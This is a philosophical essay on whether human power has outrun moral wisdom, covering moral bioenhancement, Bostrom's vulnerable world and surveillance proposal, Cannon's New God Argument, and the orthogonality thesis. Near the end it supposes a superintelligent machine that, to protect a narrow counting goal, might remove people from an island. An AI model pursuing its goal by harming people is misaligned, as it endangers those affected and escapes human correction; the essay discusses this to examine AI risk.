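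People often cause harm without knowing it, or while meaning well. In 1955 an American firm, Cutter Laboratories, sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus and left about 200 children with some degree of paralysis. Government officials had licensed the vaccine, and scientists outside the firm had devised the method for killing the virus. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still made it pay the victims. A court can decide who must answer for a harm without finding that anyone had a bad character.

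Courts can do this for people who are alive to sue. For the unborn, Jonas looked to public policy, but that also depends on many officials and voters, each of whom can reasonably think that his own vote changes nothing. His model also leaves out the love that most parents feel for their newborn before anyone tells them what they owe it, which disposes them to do their duty from the start. Very few people feel anything like this for strangers who will live five centuries from now. The argument that power brings duties is sound where somebody's interests already count, but it gives the powerful no new motive to fulfill those duties. A father who abandons his baby still has all his duties to it, and he may know this and never come back.

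## Whether human power has outrun human wisdom

Jonas thought modern people could do more than they could foresee, and Anders thought they could make more than they could imagine. Both views are forms of an older complaint that human power has grown faster than human wisdom. The complaint is about humanity as a whole, so it could be true even if power never made any individual morally worse.

People who think that power has outrun wisdom believe that eight billion people, most of them strangers, now share something like a village's only well. In a village of a hundred, anyone could poison the others through the well, but they all know one another, and a poisoner would kill his own family.

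### From Rousseau to Bergson

In 1750 Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a philosopher from Geneva, won the Academy of Dijon's prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals. The essay, usually called the First Discourse, argued that it had corrupted them. Rousseau thought that learning encourages luxury and idleness, and that polite manners hide people's real intentions. He preferred unlettered Sparta to learned Athens. His claim that morals had declined is stronger than the claim that power has outrun wisdom, which could be true even if both were growing. Sparta is also an odd model of virtue, because its citizens lived off serfs they controlled through terror.

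The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane was more hopeful in *Daedalus*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 1923. He argued that applied science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them and end them. He thought moral progress was so hard that we should welcome inventions that leave destruction as the only alternative to it.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* (1924), which he named after the son who flew too high on the wings Daedalus made. He feared science would mostly help people who already held power, and he thought their purposes were mostly bad. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a drug that makes them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to take the drug themselves first, because otherwise they would prefer to get rich by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Russell concluded that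 only kindness could save the world, and that people who knew how to produce it would not do so unless they were already kind.

Haldane's hope also depends on people surviving a disaster so they can learn from it. If a poisoned well kills ten people in a village, the survivors may learn to guard it, but that can't happen if the poison kills everyone.

In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), the French philosopher Henri Bergson described tools as extensions of the body. He wrote that machines had enormously enlarged humanity's body, while its soul had stayed the same size and was now too small to guide it. He distinguished a closed morality, which unites a group against outsiders, from an open morality that embraces everyone. He looked for the larger soul in the great mystics, whose love extended to everyone.

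### Humanity as an adolescent

The philosopher Toby Ord restated the complaint in *The Precipice* (2020). He dated the present period of danger from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, and compared humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to do lasting damage but gives little thought to the future. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. He attributed almost all of that risk to human activity and very little to asteroids or volcanoes. These figures are considered guesses, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

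In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei applied the same comparison to artificial intelligence. He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether its "social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough to use it. He concluded that survival will depend on humanity's character and determination. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds and sells AI systems, and his argument in the essay that nobody can stop the technology, or even slow it much, suits his business. But he also asks for laws that would bind his own company.

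Humanity may become wiser, but it will not do so just by getting older, so comparing it to an adolescent is too reassuring. An adolescent usually grows wiser as his brain matures and he remembers his mistakes. Humanity has no single mind to learn from its mistakes, and its most experienced members die and are replaced by newborns.

### An argument for changing human nature

The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson and the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu made the complaint into an argument in 2008. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defended it against critics. It runs roughly as follows:

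1. It is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, more and more people can harm millions of others.
3. Human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, and it is too weak to restrain everyone who will have such power.
4. It is therefore urgent to make people morally better, by genetic or other biological means if teaching is not enough.

Persson and Savulescu support the first step by pointing out that any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many. The British bioethicist John Harris called this step manifestly absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he cited Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner in 2009 and probably saved everyone on board. Persson and Savulescu answered that Schuringa could do this only because someone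 else was trying to kill the passengers, whereas a killer doesn't need an existing threat.

Harris also cited the eradication of smallpox, which still saves lives every year. But the final campaign took ten years of work in every country, while European colonists had spread the disease simply by handing out infected blankets. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes almost any card.

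Their weaker argument is that a killer takes away the victim's whole future, but a rescuer cannot claim credit for all of it, because countless other things must also go right. Yet they define a benefit as making someone better off than she would otherwise have been. By that definition, if a man pulls a woman out of the well and she lives another forty good years, he has given her those forty years, which he would have taken by pushing her in. The house of cards argument is better because it shows that destroying takes less skill than building. It doesn't show that destruction will prevail, since most villages contain far more people who would repair the well than people who would poison it.

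### How power spreads

The second step is not true of every powerful technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, some by extortionists and some by people who just wanted to see what would happen. In fact a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when he wrote. Bostrom calls this difficulty luck, and human wisdom did not create it.

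Amodei fears that biological weapons will become easier to get. He observes that people able to cause a plague have seldom wanted to. Someone with the ability probably has a doctorate, steady habits and a promising career to lose. A member of Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in Tokyo, had trained in virology, but even he tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. An AI system that guided an angry loner through every step would give him the ability without the training. On this account, long technical training has been an accidental test of character, because many of the most reckless people drop out, although few of those who finish do so because they are good.

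Amodei thinks the best objection is that such loners may not want to use the ability. Months of laboratory work might bore them, and a disease might kill them too or fail to reach the people they hate. He considers this weak protection, because it fails if even one of them wants to use the ability.

### Small groups and large ones

The third step resembles Bergson's account of closed morality. Persson and Savulescu hold that people evolved a real sense of justice but apply it mainly to their own group. They also think that people have improved morally only slightly since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, compared with technological progress over the same period.

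Some of Persson and Savulescu's own evidence counts against their view. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's calculation that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of people as the wars of a typical tribal society. Anthropologists dispute how typical the violent tribes were. But if the figures are even roughly right, people now treat strangers much better than their ancestors did, without any comparable change in their genes. Harris credits education, law and public disapproval with a dramatic fall in racism over a century. Persson and Savulescu reply that the massacres in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s show how superficial this improvement is, and that a single outbreak of violence could now kill everyone.

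Their last point is correct, but it is about weapons, not morals. People could fight less often than ever and still be in more danger if each fight could do far more damage.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that everyone with access to some technology has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, and that *n* people have access. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is

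$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one person with the technology misuses it in a given year, is one in ten million. If a thousand people have the technology, the risk is about 0.01 per cent a year, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. If a million people have it, the risk is about 9.5 per cent a year, and with ten million it is about 63 per cent, even though none of these people has become any worse.

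Moral progress might not be enough to offset wider access to dangerous technology. If everyone became half as likely to cause a catastrophe while the number of people with access grew from one million to ten million, the yearly risk would still rise from 9.5 to 39 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, each of the ten million would have to be about a hundred times less likely to cause one than people with access were at the start.

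The formula assumes that people act independently, but Amodei notes that murderers copy one another, so that serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later. With copying, there would be more quiet years and worse bad ones. The formula also does not distinguish malice from carelessness, a distinction Harris stressed, citing Chernobyl and the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. A drug that made people kinder would do little to stop a careless technician from leaving a valve open. And because *p* covers both the chance that someone tries and the chance that nobody stops him, either a lock on the well or a change of heart would lower it.

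Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He uses the name "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them, and suggests that halving their number might reduce the danger from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether wrecking civilization with the next such weapon would take one of these people, or a hundred, or ten thousand. Halving their number helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), the chance of that is about 10 per cent when the possibilities span three such ranges, and about 5 per cent when they span six.

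### Whether anyone could deliver the improvement

Persson and Savulescu think biological techniques could bring about the moral improvement that teaching has not. They regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core moral dispositions, and they cite evidence from identical twins that both are partly inherited. They also think women are on average more altruistic than men, and suggest making men more like women in this respect. They admit that the techniques are a long way off.

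Harris took the 2008 argument to mean that people should put off cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that help scientists think, until moral enhancement is ready. He replied that many people would meanwhile die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Persson and Savulescu denied wanting this delay, because finding ways to enhance people morally would itself take good science. Gordon and Ragonese use the same point against them in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that holding back cognitive enhancement would hold back moral enhancement too. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two are separate aims, since helping someone to think well partly means helping her to acquire certain moral goods.

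Harris and his opponents, Persson and Savulescu, also repeat an ancient disagreement about why people act wrongly. Harris thinks that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu think that people often know what is right and fail to do it, so they need stronger motives as well as better information. They seem right, and Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should.

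Persson and Savulescu's proposal has a more serious difficulty, which Russell had already seen. In 2008 they wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. The people who most need it would be the least likely to volunteer, so a government would have to find them and treat them by force. A government that could do this reliably could also stop them from building weapons, and people could trust it to administer the treatment only if it were already good.

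### Measuring wisdom

Saying that power has outrun wisdom implies that both can be measured. Destructive power has rough units, such as tons of explosive or the number of people one attacker can kill, but wisdom has none. The German psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues asked people to think aloud about imaginary dilemmas and had judges score what they said. We may learn something about the speakers from such scores, but we cannot collect them from ancient Athenians or use them to tell how well a government will behave in a crisis.

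Perhaps we don't need a common scale for power and wisdom. A boy may ride his bicycle sensibly and still be unfit to drive a petrol tanker, and we can see this without measuring his judgement. The useful question is whether people are wise enough for the powers they have now, but that is hard to answer from history. No one has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945, which might show good judgement or good luck. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also reports that prominent scholars think the danger was always very low. We have only one history to judge from, and the absence of a nuclear war is consistent with both views.

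Institutions also complicate the question because they can make people behave more wisely than they are. Persson and Savulescu observe that pilots, doctors and chefs are responsible for hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing this power. Institutions also multiply the good that people can do. By their estimate, most people in rich countries could each save about 1,350 lives by giving to the best aid agencies, but only because other people built those agencies. They then imagine cheap, efficient "harm agencies" that kill people in return for donations. Few drivers ever steer into a crowd, but nobody knows how much of this restraint is due to virtue rather than to police and the lack of harm agencies.

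Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a state, if they were intelligent. His devils would obey laws because each of them wanted to survive. Threats of punishment would not deter the people Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Institutions also need people to run them. Amodei points out that today's dictators depend on human beings to carry out their orders, and that those people often have limits to how cruel they will be. Machines that carried out the same orders would remove that restraint.

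### Control instead of character

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

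The default condition is roughly the present one. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, including those of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks changing these motives enough would be very hard, so a general solution would require much stronger policing and global governance.

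Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI programs check the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world, at 140 dollars per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of its output. He does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, or that such surveillance would be desirable all things considered. Critics frequently miss this, complains a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum. But Bostrom does say that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

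Bostrom thinks character matters more where few people hold the power. If only the staff of certain laboratories could make a new germ, careful screening of applicants would help for the first few years. If only a handful of states could win a war by striking first, it would matter a great deal whether their relations were as good as those between Finland and Sweden. Character would matter less where millions of ordinary people each gained a little from an act that would be ruinous if half the world did it. Doubling what people would sacrifice for others, say from 1 to 2 per cent of their income, would help only if the gain from the harmful act happened to fall between those two figures.

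A system of control still needs good people to run it. The few officers who watched the tags would have enormous power over billions of people. Bostrom adds that AI programs and other people would watch the officers, but the leaders in Bendahan's experiments behaved worse with power over three people. Amodei warns that an overreaction to terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

### The God Machine

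In 2012 Savulescu and Persson imagined a perfect form of control, a computer they called the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain that it monitors everyone's mind and can alter it within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes him change his mind or forget the idea. The machine does not prevent smaller wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself, and justified only when it prevents something worse.

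Harris finds the machine horrific. He often quotes *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people could not fall, they could not choose the good, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must". He hopes he would choose freedom over survival.

Persson and Savulescu reply with an example based on the work of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, a woman considers her reasons and decides to do the right thing. A mechanism in her brain would have forced this decision if she had started to decide otherwise, but it never had to act. She decided as she would have without it, and for the same reasons, so she seems to deserve the same praise. If so, the God Machine would not take virtue away from anyone who already had it.

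Harris (2016) answers in *Moral Blindness* that people can lose a freedom without noticing. If officials secretly cancelled your passport, you would lose something even if you never tried to travel. He also imagines the machine secretly replacing the painkillers that a dying patient has saved in case she wants to end her life. These examples show that an unnoticed loss is still a loss. But people are arguably entitled to travel and to decide how they die, whereas nobody is entitled to poison a well.

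Defenders of the machine can therefore admit that it reduces freedom and say that the loss is worth it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson's argument that the law already forbids serious crimes, and that any further loss of freedom matters less than having no victims. Persson and Savulescu also cite Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who asks why a child must suffer abuse so that people can know good and evil. Harris values a person's freedom to do wrong, but in most of these cases the wrongdoing harms someone else.

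Harris's better objection to the machine itself is that it would have to use its own judgment to tell a murder from a justified killing, and its judgment might be bad. It might decide that sight leads people into temptation, and make all future children blind. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine, but that some entries on its lists of forbidden and permitted acts should be permanent. The machine would intervene if members were about to decide to change those entries. No one could then correct a mistake in them, so the people who wrote them would have to be wiser than any legislators so far.

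Persson and Savulescu agree that the God Machine would not improve anyone morally. As *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out, someone who can no longer act on his immoral motives may still have them. By contrast, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, describes treatments that would reduce a person's biases, or his temptation to act against his own sincere judgement, which might make him better and perhaps freer too. The machine could even hinder moral improvement. King David repented because Nathan told him what he had done, but the man with the poison would forget planning a murder, so he would have nothing to repent.

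This hardly matters to the villagers who would have drunk the water, and they would be right to prefer a safe well to a virtuous neighbour who might change. But the machine only stops people from doing terrible things. It would not make anyone repair the well, share the water in a drought, or notice that the pump was leaking, so the village could still die of neglect.

Nobody can show that humanity as a whole has grown wise more slowly than it has grown powerful, because nobody can measure its wisdom. But if millions of people come to have the means to cause a catastrophe, no likely improvement in the average person's character will make everyone safe, because it would take only a handful of them to cause one. Safety will then depend on making those means hard to get or use. Only a few people will be in charge of that, and their character will matter more than ever.

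## Whether only the cooperative can keep great power

A civilization in which millions of people could each cause a catastrophe would probably not last long. If we found one that had lasted for thousands of years, one possible explanation is that its people had become good. On this view, vicious people can hold great power for a while, but their vice eventually destroys it, so anyone who has kept great power for a very long time is probably good. Unlike the claim that an almighty God must be good, this is a claim about what is likely, so one long-lived tyranny would not refute it.

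### Crafts without justice

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, the travelling teacher Protagoras tells Socrates a myth about early humans. When the gods made the animals, Epimetheus handed out speed, thick hides and hooves, and had nothing left for humans. So Prometheus stole fire for them, along with the crafts of Hephaestus and Athena. People soon had houses, clothes and food, but they lived scattered and did not know how to fight together, so wild animals killed them. When they gathered in cities for safety, they wronged one another until they scattered again and began to die out.

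Zeus then sent Hermes to bring humans justice and reverence. Hermes asked whether he should distribute these like the crafts, where one doctor is enough for many patients. Zeus told him to give everyone a share, because cities could not exist if only a few people had them. He also made a law that cities must kill anyone who had no share.

In the myth, people can have technological power without virtue, since Prometheus gave them crafts but not justice. But without justice they could not survive long enough to enjoy their crafts. Protagoras does not seem to think they needed much justice, however. He says that the worst man brought up under laws would look like a master of justice beside savages who had never had laws. He also says that a man who admits he cannot play the flute shows good sense, but that people think a man mad if he publicly admits he is dishonest. In his view, everyone ought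 to claim to be honest, whether they are or not. A city could therefore contain many people who only pretend to be honest, and Zeus's death penalty gives them a strong reason to pretend.

Protagoras also calls the art of war a part of the art of government. In the myth, people need it to defend themselves against animals. But people who have learned to fight together can use the same art against another city.

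### The gang of thieves

Socrates makes a similar argument in the first book of Plato's *Republic*. Thrasymachus has claimed that injustice is stronger than justice and that the best city will enslave others, but he admits to Socrates that a city, an army or a gang of thieves could accomplish nothing if its members wronged one another. Socrates concludes that unjust men who succeed together must have some justice among them, or they would attack one another as well as their victims, and that completely unjust people could not act effectively at all.

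Suppose a gang robs travellers. Its members share the loot fairly, nurse their wounded and never inform on one another. Socrates is right that this makes the gang more effective. But their cooperation doesn't help the travellers, who would be safer if the thieves quarrelled. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue for *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, cites John Locke's remark that outlaws keep such rules only as a convenience within their own communities. He also cites the Victorian writer Leslie Stephen, who called a thief's loyalty to his gang a spurious or class morality.

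Socrates says that injustice does the same to one person, setting him against himself until he can accomplish nothing. In the nineteenth book of *The City of God*, Augustine imagines an apparent counterexample, a robber so strong that he needs no comrades. The robber still keeps "some shadow of peace" with people he cannot kill, and he insists on peace at home, where he punishes anyone who does not obey his every look. If a whole city offered to serve him as his household does, he would leave his hiding place and live openly as a king, as greedy and wicked as before. Augustine agrees with Socrates that everyone needs peace with somebody, and adds that an unjust man wants a peace in which other people serve him.

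Earlier in the same work, Augustine asked what kingdoms without justice are "but great robberies". A robber band has a leader, a pact among its members and an agreed rule for dividing the loot. If it grows until it can seize cities and subdue peoples, it is called a kingdom because no one can punish it any more, though its members are as greedy as before. Augustine told of a pirate captured by Alexander the Great. When Alexander asked why he infested the sea, the pirate replied that he did it for the same reason Alexander seized the whole earth. He said that people called him a robber because he had one small ship, and called Alexander an emperor because he had a great fleet.

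Augustine and Socrates can both be right. The pirate needs an honest crew, and Alexander needs loyal officers. But Alexander could get a fleet without treating the people he conquered any better than the pirate treated merchants. The ancient argument therefore connects power with justice among those who hold it, but not with justice toward anyone else.

### When one quarrel can kill everyone

Modern weapons make the argument stronger. When an ancient gang quarrelled, it broke up, and the survivors could join another. Suppose instead that each of the thieves on the mountain road wears enough explosives to kill them all. One serious quarrel would then kill everyone, so if the gang is still together after twenty years, its members must have found a way to avoid such quarrels.

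In 1983 the American astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations do not survive long after they develop weapons that can destroy them. They thought that those that do survive are already fit to live with others in mutual respect. If so, any aliens we hear from are likely to be peaceful, because the others will have killed themselves before they could travel far.

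The Fermi paradox is that nobody has heard from any aliens, although the galaxy seems old enough for a fast-growing civilization to have filled it. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that exponential growth cannot last, so civilizations either grow slowly and have not reached us yet, or grow fast and collapse. According to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), they also objected that the usual statement of the paradox generalizes from the only planet whose history we know.

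*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) disputes this solution. Many civilizations on Earth have collapsed, but the human species has kept growing because others replaced them. The same could happen among the stars if even one doomed civilization sent out a colony ship before it collapsed. The solution would then work only if no doomed civilization ever did so, or if long-lived ones always chose to stay home. The objection also applies to the hope that vicious groups will destroy their own power, because another such group may replace each one that collapses.

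Even if Haqq-Misra and Baum are right, survival would require restraint, which can be selfish. For example, a gang might rob only one traveller in ten so that people keep using the road and the gang can keep robbing them.

### Cannon's Compassion Argument

Lincoln Cannon, an American philosopher and technologist, developed a more formal version of this argument. He co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members think people should use technology to become more like God. His basic reasoning, in *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must* (Cannon, 2013), is that if our distant descendants were not benevolent, they would not have survived their own technology long enough to gain great power.

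This reasoning is half of what he calls the New God Argument. The other half concludes that a superhuman civilization probably created our world, and whether such creators would deserve worship is a separate question. Version 4.0, from July 2026, puts the half about compassion as follows:

1. *Courage Assumption.* Human civilization probably will not become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman civilization.
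2. *Alignment Argument.* Either it probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization it probably will centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
3. *Decentralization Assumption.* As a superhuman civilization, we probably will decentralize power.
4. *Compassion Conclusion.* Superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.

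Let *E* be extinction before that point, *S* a superhuman civilization that centralizes power (Cannon calls this a singleton), and *C* superhuman civilizations that are more compassionate than we are. If "probably" means a chance of more than one half, the second step is

$$P(E) > \tfrac{1}{2}\ \ \text{or}\ \ P(S) > \tfrac{1}{2}\ \ \text{or}\ \ P(C) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first step makes *P(E)* less than one half, and the third step does the same for *P(S)*. Only the last option remains, so the conclusion follows.

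*Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (Wójtowicz, 2025) shows that a 2022 version of the argument, which has the same structure, depends on that meaning of "probably". It cites a survey in which people took the word to mean anything from 45 to 85 per cent. If 45 per cent is enough, an event and its opposite can both be "probable", and ruling out options no longer works. In *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument* (2025), Cannon accepts that he needs the stricter meaning and sees no problem with it.

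The stricter meaning makes the argument valid, but the conclusion may be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 60 per cent chance of becoming superhuman and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of decentralizing power. She accepts both of Cannon's assumptions, but she should think there is only a 36 per cent chance that both things will happen. Cannon's conclusion is about what superhumans would be like if there were any, so she can accept the argument and still doubt that there will ever be compassionate ones.

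The argument depends most on its second step. In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (Cannon 2015), that step relied on superhumans having more destructive capacity than we do. According to Cannon's *New God Argument Version 4.0*, later versions specified that this capacity would be decentralized, and version 3.4 widened it from destruction to power in general. He needs power to be decentralized because a ruler who held all the explosives could be cruel without anyone being able to use them against him.

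In the version Wójtowicz examined, Cannon supports the second step by arguing that humanity's power to destroy will keep growing, so humanity will stagnate or destroy itself unless its compassion grows too. Wójtowicz finds this "hardly convincing". He accepts that weapons will probably become more destructive, but does not see why people should become kinder as a result. A Mormon blogger had already objected in *New God Argument Challenges* (2010) that the argument contains no realistic mechanism for separating people with good motives from people with evil ones, and pointed out that Hitler had far more advanced technology than Mother Teresa. Christopher Bradford, then vice-president of Cannon's association, replied that a powerful group without charity will destroy itself.

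Hitler's regime lasted only twelve years, but Stalin's Soviet Union, which had killed millions of its own people, helped defeat it and survived until 1991. Two examples cannot settle how often cruelty brings down a regime, and both concern states whose enemies could defeat them without killing everyone. We have no record for civilizations that can destroy themselves, but we can use invented numbers to show how a mechanism of the kind Bradford had in mind would work.

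### What survival would be evidence of

Suppose that there are a thousand civilizations with the means to destroy themselves. Half of them are reckless and face a 1 per cent risk of doing so every year. The other half are safe and face a risk of 0.01 per cent. If the risks stay constant, the share of survivors that are safe after *t* years is

$$\frac{0.9999^{t}}{0.9999^{t} + 0.99^{t}}$$

After 500 years, about 476 of the safe civilizations remain and only three of the reckless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the survivors are safe. The blogger asked for something that would separate the good from the bad, and this does so without anyone examining motives, because the reckless die. But after 81 years, about as long as humans have had atomic bombs, 31 per cent of the survivors would still be reckless, so our own survival since 1945 is only weak evidence that we are safe.

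The calculation also doesn't show why the safe civilizations are safe. Only one in ten might be safe because its people are good, while the others are safe because officials watch everybody or because one ruler has taken all the dangerous weapons.

| What the civilization relies on | Yearly risk | At the start | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 0.01% | 50 | 48 |
| Surveillance or a single ruler | 0.01% | 450 | 428 |
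| Nothing, because it is reckless | 1% | 500 | 3 |

As reckless civilizations have died out, the share of civilizations that are safe through virtue has doubled, from 5 per cent to about 10. Further extinctions cannot raise that share much, because civilizations under control die out no faster than virtuous ones.

Sagan might have answered that control does not last. Rulers die, their heirs fight, and officials who watch everybody may start plotting against one another. Suppose the controlled civilizations face a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, ten times the risk for the virtuous ones. After 5,000 years, about thirty virtuous civilizations and three controlled ones would be left, so long survival would be good evidence of virtue.

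But one could just as easily assign the higher risk to virtuous civilizations. A civilization that relies on virtue needs it in nearly everyone who has access to the weapons, since one person in millions may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the two risks are swapped, about 273 controlled civilizations and probably no virtuous ones remain after 5,000 years. Whether lasting power is evidence of virtue depends on whether virtue is safer than control over very long periods, and no one has observed a civilization long enough to know.

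Cannon's Decentralization Assumption excludes civilizations under a single ruler. He says we may have practical and moral reasons to trust that power will be spread out. Those could be good reasons to work for such a future, but they are not evidence that it will happen. If centralized control were safer, his assumption would be false for most of the civilizations that lasted.

### Courtesy among the armed

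Suppose Cannon is right about decentralization, and nobody rules the thieves with the explosive belts. After twenty years, they share everything, apologize quickly and sit up all night with anyone who seems unhappy, because an unhappy man might kill them all. Cannon expects something similar of superhumans. He writes that spreading out power would depend on cooperation to an extent "practically indistinguishable from compassion". He had mentioned the difference between "instrumental cooperation" and "internalized compassion" in 2015, when discussing what might stop intelligent machines from destroying us. In his reply to Wójtowicz, he proposed to define compassion by observable behaviour rather than unobservable emotions.

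This is a reasonable proposal for beings whose minds we could hardly hope to understand. It may also be enough for the thieves, since courtesy keeps a man as safe as affection does, for as long as it lasts. While all the belts work, nobody watching the gang can tell whether its members care about each other or are only afraid. But a difference in motives can show up in behaviour when circumstances change. For example, a thief's belt might get wet, so that everyone knows it will never go off again. If the others still share their food with him, they probably cared about him, whereas if they take his share, they were only afraid of him.

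As Augustine's remark about Christ suggests, restraint is good evidence of justice only in someone who could have acted otherwise. In a civilization where anyone can destroy everyone, nobody can safely mistreat his neighbours. People there have to cooperate, so their cooperation is poor evidence of compassion.

The travellers on the road have no belts. Wójtowicz asks whether superhumans would feel compassion for other superhumans, animals or artificial intelligence. He also asks what compassion would be worth among beings who no longer suffer, as transhumanists usually picture them. If we ever met such a civilization, we would be in the travellers' position. Its members could be gentle with one another, and it could have lasted a million years because of that, yet it could still treat us as Alexander treated the peoples he conquered.

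Some of Cannon's earliest versions did deal with outsiders. According to one, if an advanced civilization within reach could probably have stopped our progress, then how far we have progressed shows how benevolent it must at least be. But it may have left us alone for other reasons, just as the thieves may let a beggar pass because he has nothing to steal or because they did not see him. In another version, a civilization creates worlds like those in its own past, which gives it reason to suspect that its own world was created too. It would then treat its creatures at least as well as it expects its own creator to treat it. This would give the strong a reason to be kind to the weak, which the thieves lack. But it works only if the strong believe that their creator is watching and will treat them as they treat others, and even then they might be kind out of fear.

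Cannon claims less than his formal argument suggests. He calls his reasoning a probabilistic generalization and accepts that evil superintelligence may still arise, at least occasionally. He expects good superintelligence to keep a general advantage but never to eliminate its rival, so he thinks people will always need technical defences and an education in compassion. Even if evil gods must fall, as his title says, they could do a great deal of harm first, just as a gang that eventually blows itself up could rob travellers for thirty years beforehand.

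A civilization that has held great power for thousands of years has very probably found a way not to destroy itself. If that power is also widely spread among its members, they have probably learned to treat one another with care. But neither fact gives a stranger without power much reason to trust the civilization.

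## Whether greater intelligence brings goodness

Lincoln Cannon expected advanced civilizations to be compassionate because those that weren't would destroy themselves. Many people share this hope for a simpler reason: they think a mind far more intelligent than ours would see more clearly what is right and therefore act better. Intelligence is a source of power because it helps an agent work out how to get what it wants. If it also brought goodness, at least one kind of power would make its holder morally better as it grew.

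Suppose some programmers build a machine to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and it becomes far more intelligent than any human. People spoil its count by carrying sand away on their feet. The machine could soon think of a way to empty the island of people. Would it also realize that it shouldn't, and would realizing this stop it?

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He illustrated it with the goal of counting the sand on the island of Boracay. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible mind.

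Nick Bostrom thought that people find it hard to believe a mind could have strange goals because they know only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its young because it would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these.

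Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. He deliberately left out any ability to tell which ends are worth having. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be very skilled at pursuing the ends he has, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

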